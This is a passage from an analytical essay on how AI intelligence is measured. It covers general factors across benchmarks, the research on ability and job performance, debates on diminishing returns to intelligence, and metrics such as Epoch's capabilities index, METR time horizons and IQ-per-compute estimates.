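A score of zero may also depend on how the testers set the task. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate hidden rules with the same card-sorting test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, and Haznitrama's group found that language models did better on it, relative to people, than on their other two tests. A strict geometric mean would also give a score of 0 to a blind person who failed every visual test, so it can't be a sensible measure of general intelligence. Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean hides a missing ability, but it would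 be better to publish the score for each ability and let people choose weights for their own purposes.

### What a large first factor is good for

In practice, a general factor is mainly useful for prediction. Suppose that one factor explains 75% of the variance on each of ten benchmarks, which is the average in the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, and that the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Models' scores on one benchmark then explain 56% of the variance on another, and their average scores over nine benchmarks explain 72% of the variance on the tenth. Someone choosing between models can therefore learn a lot from a few scores, and running ten similar benchmarks is partly a waste of money. This holds whether the factor is caused by compute, better data or a combination of many things, as long as new models resemble those in the sample.

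The prediction is much less reliable for abilities outside the original set of tests. In the same study, scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also tests abstract visual patterns. The second figure is based on only six models. The near-zero correlation suggests that one factor can account for most of the variation across ten benchmarks because they resemble one another.

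Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every system in a sample lacks, or one that they all share, such as flight among pigeons. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a sample scored zero on that test, a researcher would have to leave it out, and the general factor would look just as strong despite the missing ability.

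## Does more intelligence bring ever smaller gains in output?

A higher score on a general factor, for a person or a language model, doesn't show how much more work an employer can expect. Some writers on AI think that intelligence has diminishing returns, so that each further step in ability adds less output than the step before, while others think that each step adds more. (Spearman's law of diminishing returns is a different claim, about how much of the variation in test scores g explains.) Most of the evidence is about people, because psychologists have long compared test scores with performance at work.

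### Test scores and supervisors' ratings

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports the best-known correlation between general mental ability and job performance, 0.51, which means that ability explains 26% of the variance in performance. The figure comes from studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). In most of these studies, current employees took the tests and their supervisors rated their work, so "performance" means a supervisor's opinion, not measured output.

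The average correlation in the raw data was only 0.28. The psychologist John Hunter raised it with two corrections. The first was for unreliable ratings, since supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60, and he divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 to get 0.36. This is Spearman's correction applied to one of the two measures. The second was for range restriction. Employers have already turned some applicants away, so employees vary less in ability than applicants do, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. Hunter estimated that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.51.

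Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, rejected the second step. Employers in the GATB studies hadn't used the test to choose their staff, so hiring could only have narrowed the range of scores indirectly. Suppose an employer hires the top half of its applicants. The standard deviation of test scores among those hired falls to about 0.60 of its original value if the employer ranks applicants by the test, but only to about 0.92 if it ranks them by an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5. Sackett and colleagues found no common selection method that correlated with ability tests at much more than 0.5, and Hunter's figure would need a correlation of at least 0.8. They left the correction out, added newer American studies and two European reviews, and arrived at 0.31, or about 10% of the variance. Their 2023 follow-up,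 *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, gives an updated estimate of 0.23, from studies done since 2000.

The revision started a long argument. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that the GATB manual lists the spread of scores in every group of workers, and that Hunter calculated his correction by comparing these figures with those for the working population. They add that hiring is only one cause of the narrower range, since firms also dismiss some people and promote others, and the best candidates may turn down offers.

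*A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, is stronger than the original argument because it uses data. They had the raw scores from a later set of GATB studies with about 38,000 people. Hunter's method, with an adjustment that both sides consider reasonable, gave a spread among applicants only 6% larger than the spread among employees. A 2019 reanalysis of Hunter's studies also found less range restriction than he had. With the same adjustment, it implies that applicants' scores were about 16% more spread out than employees' scores. Correcting 0.36 for that difference gives roughly 0.41, halfway between the two sides' estimates.

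So 0.51 looks too high for ratings, and 0.31 is probably a little low, since it assumes almost no restriction. The dispute continues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote.

### Ratings and measured performance

The correlation between ability and job performance depends more on how performance is measured than on which correction is applied. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes reanalysed some of Hunter's data from outside the GATB programme. Ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job performance, with neither figure corrected for range restriction. The gap was larger in a US Army project. After correction for range restriction, g correlated at 0.15 with a factor based on ratings and at 0.65 with general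 soldiering proficiency, which combined hands-on tests, knowledge tests and some ratings.

*Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (Hunter, 1986) attributes much of this to what workers know. Among civilians, job knowledge correlated at 0.80 with both ability and performance. Supervisors may not see enough of a person's work to judge that knowledge, and their ratings also reflect how people get on with one another.

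Sackett and colleagues agree that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings, but object that hands-on tests measure what people can do at their best, not what they typically do. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, partly because personality also predicts scores on these tests, which it presumably wouldn't if everyone were trying their hardest. Either way, a hands-on test is closer to output than a rating is, but it doesn't measure how much a worker gets done in a year.

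### Why a correlation can't show a curve

None of these correlations, whether 0.23 or 0.65, says anything about diminishing returns. A correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, and curves that bend in opposite directions can fit a line equally well. Here is the output of five workers in two invented jobs:

| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the first job | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
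| Output in the second job | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

In the first job, each step up in ability adds less output than the one before (4, 3, 2, then 1), while in the second each step adds more. The correlation between ability and output is 0.97 in both jobs.

A low correlation between intelligence and performance means that other things, such as effort, luck or errors in the ratings, also affect the measure of performance. It isn't evidence of diminishing returns. To detect those, a researcher has to compare the slope in different parts of the range of intelligence scores, or add a squared term to the regression equation, as in some tests of Spearman's law.

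### Tests for diminishing returns in people

In 1990, Coward and Sackett used 174 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to test whether gains in job performance shrink as ability rises. They found statistically significant curves about as often as chance alone would produce them. The studies mostly used supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and a typical study had too few very able people to reveal a plateau at the top.

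Larger samples made it possible to test the "good-enough hypothesis" that ability helps up to some threshold and makes no difference above it. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, 2011) tested it with four data sets, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* One had the SAT scores and first-year grades of more than 150,000 students at 110 American colleges. Another had Army aptitude scores and later job performance evaluations for more than 5,000 people. The other two had high school test scores and college grades.

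In all four data sets, people with higher scores did better throughout the range. The relationship was often stronger at the top than at the bottom, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Three of the four data sets measured grades rather than output or pay. That makes the result more surprising, because grades have a maximum and abler students may choose harder courses, both of which should flatten the curve. Thomas Coyle's 2015 article, subtitled "Linear Effects Dominate", also looked for curves in the relationships between g, admissions tests and college grades, using the National Longitudinal Surveys and College Board data on 160,670 students.

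The most direct evidence on very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which grew out of a talent search that Julian Stanley launched in 1972. It gave twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, a test for high-school seniors, because ordinary tests for their age are too easy to separate the top 1% from one another. Benbow (1992) found that differences within this top 1% were related to achievement in mathematics and science over the next ten years. Later follow-ups found that the top quarter of the group earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter.

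Patents are a kind of output, unlike grades or degrees, although most people never get one and counting them doesn't measure how valuable each one is. These results make it hard to argue that ability stops mattering somewhere below the top 1%, but they don't show whether gains at that level are larger or smaller than gains lower down.

### Output in simple and complex jobs

The clearest data on output come from a 1990 review by Hunter and colleagues of studies that measured or counted what employees produced. In Schmidt and Hunter's summary of that review, the standard deviation of output was 19% of the average for unskilled and semi-skilled workers, 32% for skilled workers, and 48% for managers and professionals.

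To estimate how much one standard deviation of ability adds to output, we can multiply each of these spreads by the correlation between ability and performance.

| Type of job | Spread of output | Gain if the correlation is 0.31 | Gain if it is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| Skilled | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| Managerial and professional | 48% | 15% | 24% |

These gains are rough estimates because they assume that ability correlates with output as strongly as it does with ratings, and equally in every kind of job. They suggest that extra ability raises output more in complex work. Within any one job, output could still rise in a straight line with ability. But abler people tend to move into more complex jobs, so across a whole economy output could rise more steeply at higher levels of ability, even if the relationship were straight in each occupation.

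### Ability among top earners

The best-known evidence for a plateau concerns pay. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

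The study calculated the average ability of men at each level of pay, but the question about returns concerns the average pay of men at each level of ability. The plateau it found therefore doesn't prove that ability above that level brings no more money. Suppose there are 1,000 men of average ability, 500 who are one standard deviation above average and 100 who are two above. Their chances of earning a high wage are 2%, 10% and 40%, so 20, 50 and 40 of them earn one. Luck then gives one in ten of these high earners, regardless of ability, an enormous wage, which makes 2, 5 and 4 men. The average ability of the high earners and of those with enormous wages is the same, 1.18 standard deviations above the mean, even though each step in ability multiplied a man's chance of an enormous wage by four or five.

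The Swedish result is good evidence that something other than ability, such as luck or family background, determines who reaches the very top of the pay scale. It is weak evidence about the returns to ability and even weaker evidence about output, because a chief executive's salary may have little to do with how much more they produce than a deputy does.

### The curve depends on the scale

All the tests for curves have a deeper problem, because the distances between IQ scores come from the test-makers' decision to fit them to a bell curve. Stretching the scale in one place and squeezing it in another would keep everyone in the same order but change the shape of every graph of output against IQ.

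Say that output rises by exactly 10 units for every 15 points of IQ, which is a straight line. Then express the same people's scores as percentiles:

| IQ | Percentile | Output | Gain per percentile point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | |
| 115 | 84.1 | 110 | 0.3 |
| 130 | 97.7 | 120 | 0.7 |
| 145 | 99.9 | 130 | 4.7 |

The straight line has become a steep curve with increasing returns. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 could just as easily give it diminishing returns. The first invented job, where output rose from 0 to 10 in ever smaller steps over five levels of ability, can also be given increasing returns. Replacing the ability scores 1 to 5 with 0, 8, 11, 12 and 12.25 preserves their order, but the gain per point then rises from 0.5 to 1, 2 and finally 4.

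So whether g has diminishing returns cannot be settled until someone gives a reason for using one scale and not another. This problem affects only some of the findings of Arneson, Sackett and Beatty. Their evidence against a threshold holds, because stretching the scale cannot turn a rising curve into a flat one. The comparison between jobs also holds if the same ability scale applies to all of them, because stretching it would affect every job in the same way. But their finding that the curve is steeper at the top applies only to the scales they used.

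An item response model seems to offer a better scale, because its units have a fixed meaning in terms of the odds of success. On this scale, the gains on any one problem must eventually shrink, because the chance of success levels off as it approaches 100%. But a more able solver can move on to harder problems, and total output then depends on how much those problems are worth.

Suppose there is one problem at each level of difficulty, and a solver can solve every problem up to its level of ability. If every problem is worth 1, total output rises in a straight line as ability increases. If each problem is worth half as much as the one below it, the total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and never reaches 2. If each is worth twice as much as the one below it, the total goes 1, 3, 7, 15. The solver is the same in all three cases, so whether returns diminish depends on the value of solving harder problems.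 This is also the main disagreement about machines.

### Altman's super-exponential value

The most optimistic claim comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in his 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that the social and economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. Each step would multiply the value by a larger number than the step before, whereas in exponential growth that number stays the same.

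Altman does specify a scale, at least roughly. He equates a model's intelligence with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step requires multiplying the resources by some fixed amount. The following figures are invented, with a tenfold increase in resources at each step:

| Step | Resources | Value | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
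| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 105 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 945 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,395 | 0.10 |

The value is multiplied by 3, then 5, 7, 9 and 11, so it grows super-exponentially with intelligence. But an investor who looked at value per unit of resources would see diminishing returns for the first four steps. Altman and a sceptic could therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether returns are diminishing, because Altman compares value with intelligence and the sceptic compares it with resources. Altman gave no measurements to support his claim, and he runs a company that needs investors to believe something like it.

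### Chollet's upper bound

Chollet defended nearly the opposite position in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith discusses on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum, not a quantity like height that can increase without limit. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder". Once a ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing makes little difference. He accepts that clever people aren't quite at the optimum, and that machines will also have faster processing and unlimited memory with perfect recall. But he argues that people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

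Shrinking gains follow from François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Suppose any learner needs at least 30 bits of relevant information to master a task, and a person needs 60. A system that closed half of the gap would need 45 bits, saving 15. Closing half of the remaining gap would save 7.5 bits, and the next half 3.75. The gains have to shrink because the total possible saving is 30 bits.

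The existence of an optimum doesn't show that people are close to it. If a person needed 60,000 bits instead of 60, the same limit would leave room for a two-thousandfold improvement. Chollet's belief that people are near the optimum is a conjecture, because nobody has calculated the optimum for ordinary tasks, and doing so would run into the same problems with Kolmogorov complexity that affect the rest of his measure.

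A small gain in efficiency or accuracy can bring a large gain in output. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of these jobs, and one who is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Returns then diminish, since a worker who is right 99.99% of the time finishes 99%. But if the jobs grow to 10,000 steps, going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy brings a large gain, because the less accurate worker almost never finishes a job and the more accurate one finishes 37%.

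### Irreducible error

Noah Smith quotes a more specific reason for a limit from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Many events are partly random, so even the best possible predictor will get some of them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call this irreducible error and think people are already close to it in many areas. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations matter enough for a machine to far outperform us. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with the help of simple software.

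Tossing a biased coin shows how this works. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the best strategy is to always guess heads, and no amount of intelligence will be right more than 73% of the time in the long run. An old formula called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads after $M$ heads and $N$ tails as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Yudkowsky uses this example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The rule's estimate will probably reach about three quarters within the first dozen tosses. A predictor that knew the exact figure from the start would do only slightly better.

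But Yudkowsky's next example shows that error can look irreducible when it isn't. Suppose the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated indefinitely. Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, so someone who relied on it would always guess tails and be wrong a third of the time. They might conclude that this error was irreducible, but someone who noticed the pattern would soon make no mistakes. Irreducible error depends on both the process and the information available, so nobody can measure it by observing that the best current predictors have stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about elections, but human forecasters' failure to do better isn't enough to establish it.

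Noah Smith adds that gathering more data can have severely diminishing returns in a chaotic system. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every day, for example, halving the error extends a useful forecast by only one day, and extending it by ten days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that reasoning fills in the gaps between known facts, which works very well in mathematics and programming, but doesn't produce new facts about a complex world.

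The ceiling on accuracy is the strongest argument for diminishing returns, because it doesn't depend on how one measures intelligence. But it limits accuracy, not output. Someone who makes 10,000 one-dollar bets at even odds and wins 51% of them can expect to gain $200. Winning 52% would double the expected gain to $400, although the error rate would fall only from 49% to 48%.

### Yudkowsky on human evolution

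In 2017, Yudkowsky replied to an earlier essay by Chollet, and some of the arguments in that exchange recur in the 2026 posts. Chollet had written that if the brain determined problem-solving ability, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, but that they mostly don't. Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning would let a chimpanzee conclude that no human could walk on the moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

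Yudkowsky argues from genetics that people's minds can differ only in details. A complex new mental ability would need many genes working together. If it needed ten and each were present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could not strongly favour any of them. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal within a species. He concludes that all humans occupy "one tiny little dot" among possible minds, so studying the differences between people can't reveal the limits of intelligence.

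Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge them only while the benefit of a little more brain outweighs the extra energy it needs. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for the last few million years. He infers that the benefit of extra brain was rising over that time, presumably because better mental "software" made use of it.

This is suggestive, but larger brains might instead have become easier to sustain, for instance because our ancestors found better food. They could also have helped individuals outwit rivals and so have more children, without making the group more productive. The horizontal axis has also changed again, from test scores to brain size.

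The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness as evidence about output. People had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, and Chollet rightly emphasises that much of our problem-solving relies on knowledge other people have built up. Part of the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer therefore comes from culture. Yudkowsky can reply that chimpanzees haven't accumulated a civilization because they lack our abilities. If so, a modest increase in ability eventually led to an enormous increase in output at least once, but that doesn't show that the same would happen again above our level.

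AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, is his best example of an apparent limit that applied only to humans. In three days of playing against itself, it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Narayanan and Kapoor would count Go, like chess, as an exception.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because Yudkowsky also accepts that returns on thinking speed may diminish steeply. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, but had no faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. He argues that this would still transform the world, and that a limit prevents harm only if it is low enough.

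### Beyond the human range

The human data can't decide between these views, because they cover only a few standard deviations. Most people in a study of job performance lie within two standard deviations of the average, and even the ablest person alive would be only a little more than six above it. Consider two formulas for output, where $a$ is ability in standard deviations:

$$0.3a - 0.01a^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3a + 0.01a^2$$

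For someone two standard deviations above the average, the formulas give 0.56 and 0.64. A study of 5,000 people would usually fail to distinguish either curve from a straight line. At 15 standard deviations, the formulas give 2.25 and 6.75, and only the first has reached its peak. However, 15 standard deviations would have no meaning on a scale based on rank, like IQ.

The record of AI systems is more relevant, but it is hard to interpret so far. Noah Smith observes that AI has recently disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, while American productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Diminishing returns would explain this, but so would governance and other frictions, which the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames in a passage Smith quotes. For example, a more intelligent assistant doesn't shorten a firm's year-long wait for a permit.

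Smith thinks AI could greatly increase output even if Chollet is right about individual minds. One reason is that people can build more data centres and run more copies. Another is that computers can record and combine practical know-how that is now scattered among thousands of employees. For example, he says mirrors made by the German company Zeiss are hard to copy because no single person knows how to make them. AI might also find regularities too complicated for a person to understand or explain, as language models seem to have done with grammar. If so, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with good tools can do most of what a machine can, because people have to break a problem into pieces small enough to explain to one another.

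Extra copies of an AI system avoid the problem of diminishing returns to ability only when the work divides into separate parts, as when a thousand accountants do a thousand tax returns. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves online with the advice of four chess masters. Yudkowsky cites the game as a case where many weaker players didn't add up to one stronger one. AI systems may cooperate better than people do, since they can exchange far more information, so the value of extra copies will depend on the task and on how well the copies communicate.

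## What each definition puts into a model of AI capability

Anyone who forecasts the effects of AI has to choose a number to represent its intelligence, and that choice partly determines the forecast. One common choice is a single score fitted to many benchmarks, which is the nearest thing AI researchers have to an IQ. Another is the length of the tasks a system can complete. Economists tend instead to use the share of tasks that AI can do, how cheaply it does them, or the amount of computing power behind it.

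### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models from different years even after the older benchmarks become too easy. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind.

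The index is an item response model with one extra term. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term is the slope, $\alpha_b$, which determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% point, where the two are equal. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

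| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, because none of them are known in advance. Suppose model A takes only an easy benchmark and gets 50%, model C takes only a hard one and gets 73%, and model B takes both and gets 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. B is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, and C is 1 unit above the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one, and C is 4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

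The zero and the unit are still arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A were at 130 and C at 150 in the example, each unit would be worth 5 points and B would be at 140. B's position also depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.5, the same benchmark scores would put C 6 units above A, and B would drop to about 137.

Real scores never fit perfectly, so Epoch reports a 90% interval for each model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every test would have no ECI, so Epoch has to keep adding harder tests.

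### How the ECI differs from g

Like a g score, the ECI summarises a set of tests on which solvers tend to do well or badly across the board. It gives more weight to benchmarks with steep slopes, much as a g score gives more weight to tests with high loadings. But a g score measures where a person stands in a group, whereas the ECI measures where a model stands relative to the benchmarks and the two anchor models. Once Epoch has estimated the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, it can place a new model from that model's scores alone. A thousand identical copies of a program could therefore all have an ECI of 150, although a group whose members don't differ has no g. The index still depends partly on the population of models, because Epoch needs models that differ from one another to estimate the slopes.

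Factor analysis can also show that one factor isn't enough, but the ECI formula always gives each model one number. Some people have therefore extended it. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities and adds human baselines to the data. One reason was that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, and the post calls putting people and models on one axis "arguably quite objectionable". Epoch itself publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

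### Reading an ECI score

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

On its website, Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and supplies curves for converting it into predicted benchmark scores, which anyone can check against test results. Given the two slopes above, an increase in ECI from GPT-5's 150 to Astra's 167 should raise a model's score from 72% to 99% on ARC-AGI and from 59% to 85% on WeirdML. Another 17 ECI points would add only 1 percentage point on ARC-AGI and 11 on WeirdML.

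The ECI can't show that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5, even though Astra's score of 167 is 11% higher than GPT-5's 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch's original scale, and its score rose to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that we can't tell from the data whether the 17 points from GPT-5 to Astra are a smaller step than the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, because the distances depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve except for its position and slope. If the curves could also differ in shape, the scores would support only a ranking. The ranking contains most of the information, since models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks.

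This matters for claims about the speed of progress, which are usually stronger when two measures agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that a separate measure, the time horizon, began to rise 40% faster that October.

The essay offers another explanation for the acceleration, that the tests changed. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out in 2024, just as developers started to build models that were good at those things. The benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the earlier ones. Average scores could therefore have jumped without a matching rise in general ability. The essay finds a similar change in the tasks behind the time horizon, so the two measures may share a distortion. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows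 no acceleration.

The essay calls this far from conclusive, and one benchmark that shows no acceleration is weak evidence. But the essay's objection weakens the argument from agreement. It doesn't cast doubt on the improvement itself, since a change in the tests can't explain why newer models beat older ones on the same questions.

Education researchers have met the same difficulty when they link tests for young children to tests for teenagers. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school. Epoch has less data than these researchers, who have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. It has a few dozen benchmarks and roughly 200 models, most of which have been run on only a minority of the benchmarks.

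### Task length in human hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It fits the same S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $h$ is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons for other levels of reliability depend on the slope. These are the figures for two invented systems that both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours:

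| Reliability | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 48 minutes |

An employer who can check the work and discard half of it might find the two systems equally useful, but one who needs the work to be right nearly every time would find the second far more useful.

The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of nearly 2.5. The 80% horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.4. The newer model's success rate therefore falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and its gains came mostly on tasks where it often fails.

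Newer models have since exceeded the measure's reliable range. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* details other limits of the tasks. The tasks are fairly tidy problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest quarter are mostly single programming steps, and most of the rest are longer projects that need many steps in a row. One curve has to fit both kinds, even though the longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps.

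A model can do better on the tests and get a lower time horizon. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. Success on all the short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Task length also depends on who does the task. When METR timed people on tasks from its own codebase, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired as a baseline. If that ratio held for every task, a 12-hour horizon based on the outsiders' times would be little more than an hour based on the engineers' times.

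### Is progress exponential?

A duration has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a time horizon has doubled, but this may not mean that capability has doubled. If capability were proportional to horizon, the 426-minute increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger gain than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which adds up to 293 minutes.

The essay proposes instead that human working time rises exponentially with difficulty. A question that a mathematics student answers in an hour might take a bright outsider weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the human time by a constant, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth in horizons. METR's data are consistent with this. A model's horizon doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks it completes,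 so the success rate rises in a nearly straight line while the horizon grows exponentially.

One reasonable argument for taking the exponential literally is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on jobs twice as long may well be worth twice as much. So far, though, output does not seem to track the horizon closely. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. The logarithm of the horizon seems to be the better measure of ability, though the horizon itself seems more useful for judging which jobs a manager could consider handing over.

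Neither measures how fast the system works. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but the system might need ten minutes or two days. Doubling a model's hardware can roughly halve its response time without changing its horizon.

Developers therefore have to report speed separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75. The times, which come from OpenAI's own simulations, imply that Astra was about 1.9 times as fast, or somewhat more at equal reliability, because it also succeeded more often. A single score for computer use would not have shown both improvements.

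### IQ points per unit of compute

The IQ scale remains appealing because people feel they know what a 30-point difference means. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong estimated that an AI system gains somewhere between 25 and 100 IQ points from a tenfold increase in effective compute, with 50 as a rough best guess. Effective compute is the computing used to train the system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

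The estimate comes from matching the widths of two sets of curves. Models typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark as developers increase effective compute by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, or about one on average. On IQ tests built with item response models, people go from a 10% to a 90% chance of answering a question correctly over a range of 25 to 70 or more IQ points, or about 50 on average. If both sets of curves measure the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

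On this scale, a 50-point gain takes a system from a 10% chance of success to 90%, which multiplies its odds by 81. A 100-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by 81 squared, or 6,561. If one system gets a question right 1% of the time, a system 100 points above it would get it right 98.5% of the time. The post therefore treats a 100-point gap anywhere on the scale as decisive in any contest that depends on solving problems.

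The estimate also implies that going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in effective compute. At one increase a year, the rate the post gives for recent progress, that would take 18 years, and physical limits on power and computing would probably be reached first. If each tenfold increase added 100 IQ points instead of 50, it would take nine years, and if each added 25, it would take 36.

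All of this assumes that the two widths are comparable. They may not be, because the post compares whole benchmarks with single IQ questions, and a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions makes its curve wider. The tasks are different too. As the post recommends, a proper test would give the same unpublished questions to people and to models of many sizes and compare the curves question by question. The closest existing data, from a project that gives AI models unpublished IQ-style questions, show gains of only 15 to 20 points a year. The post treats this as a lower bound, because models have such uneven abilities that their overall scores rise slowly.

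The exchange rate also fits people poorly. Three standard deviations either side of the average is a range of 90 IQ points, which would correspond to a difference of about 60 times in effective compute. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use. The post suggests that some brains may use better algorithms, or devote more neurons to abstract reasoning. Either could be true, but then IQ doesn't track compute in people, which undermines the analogy.

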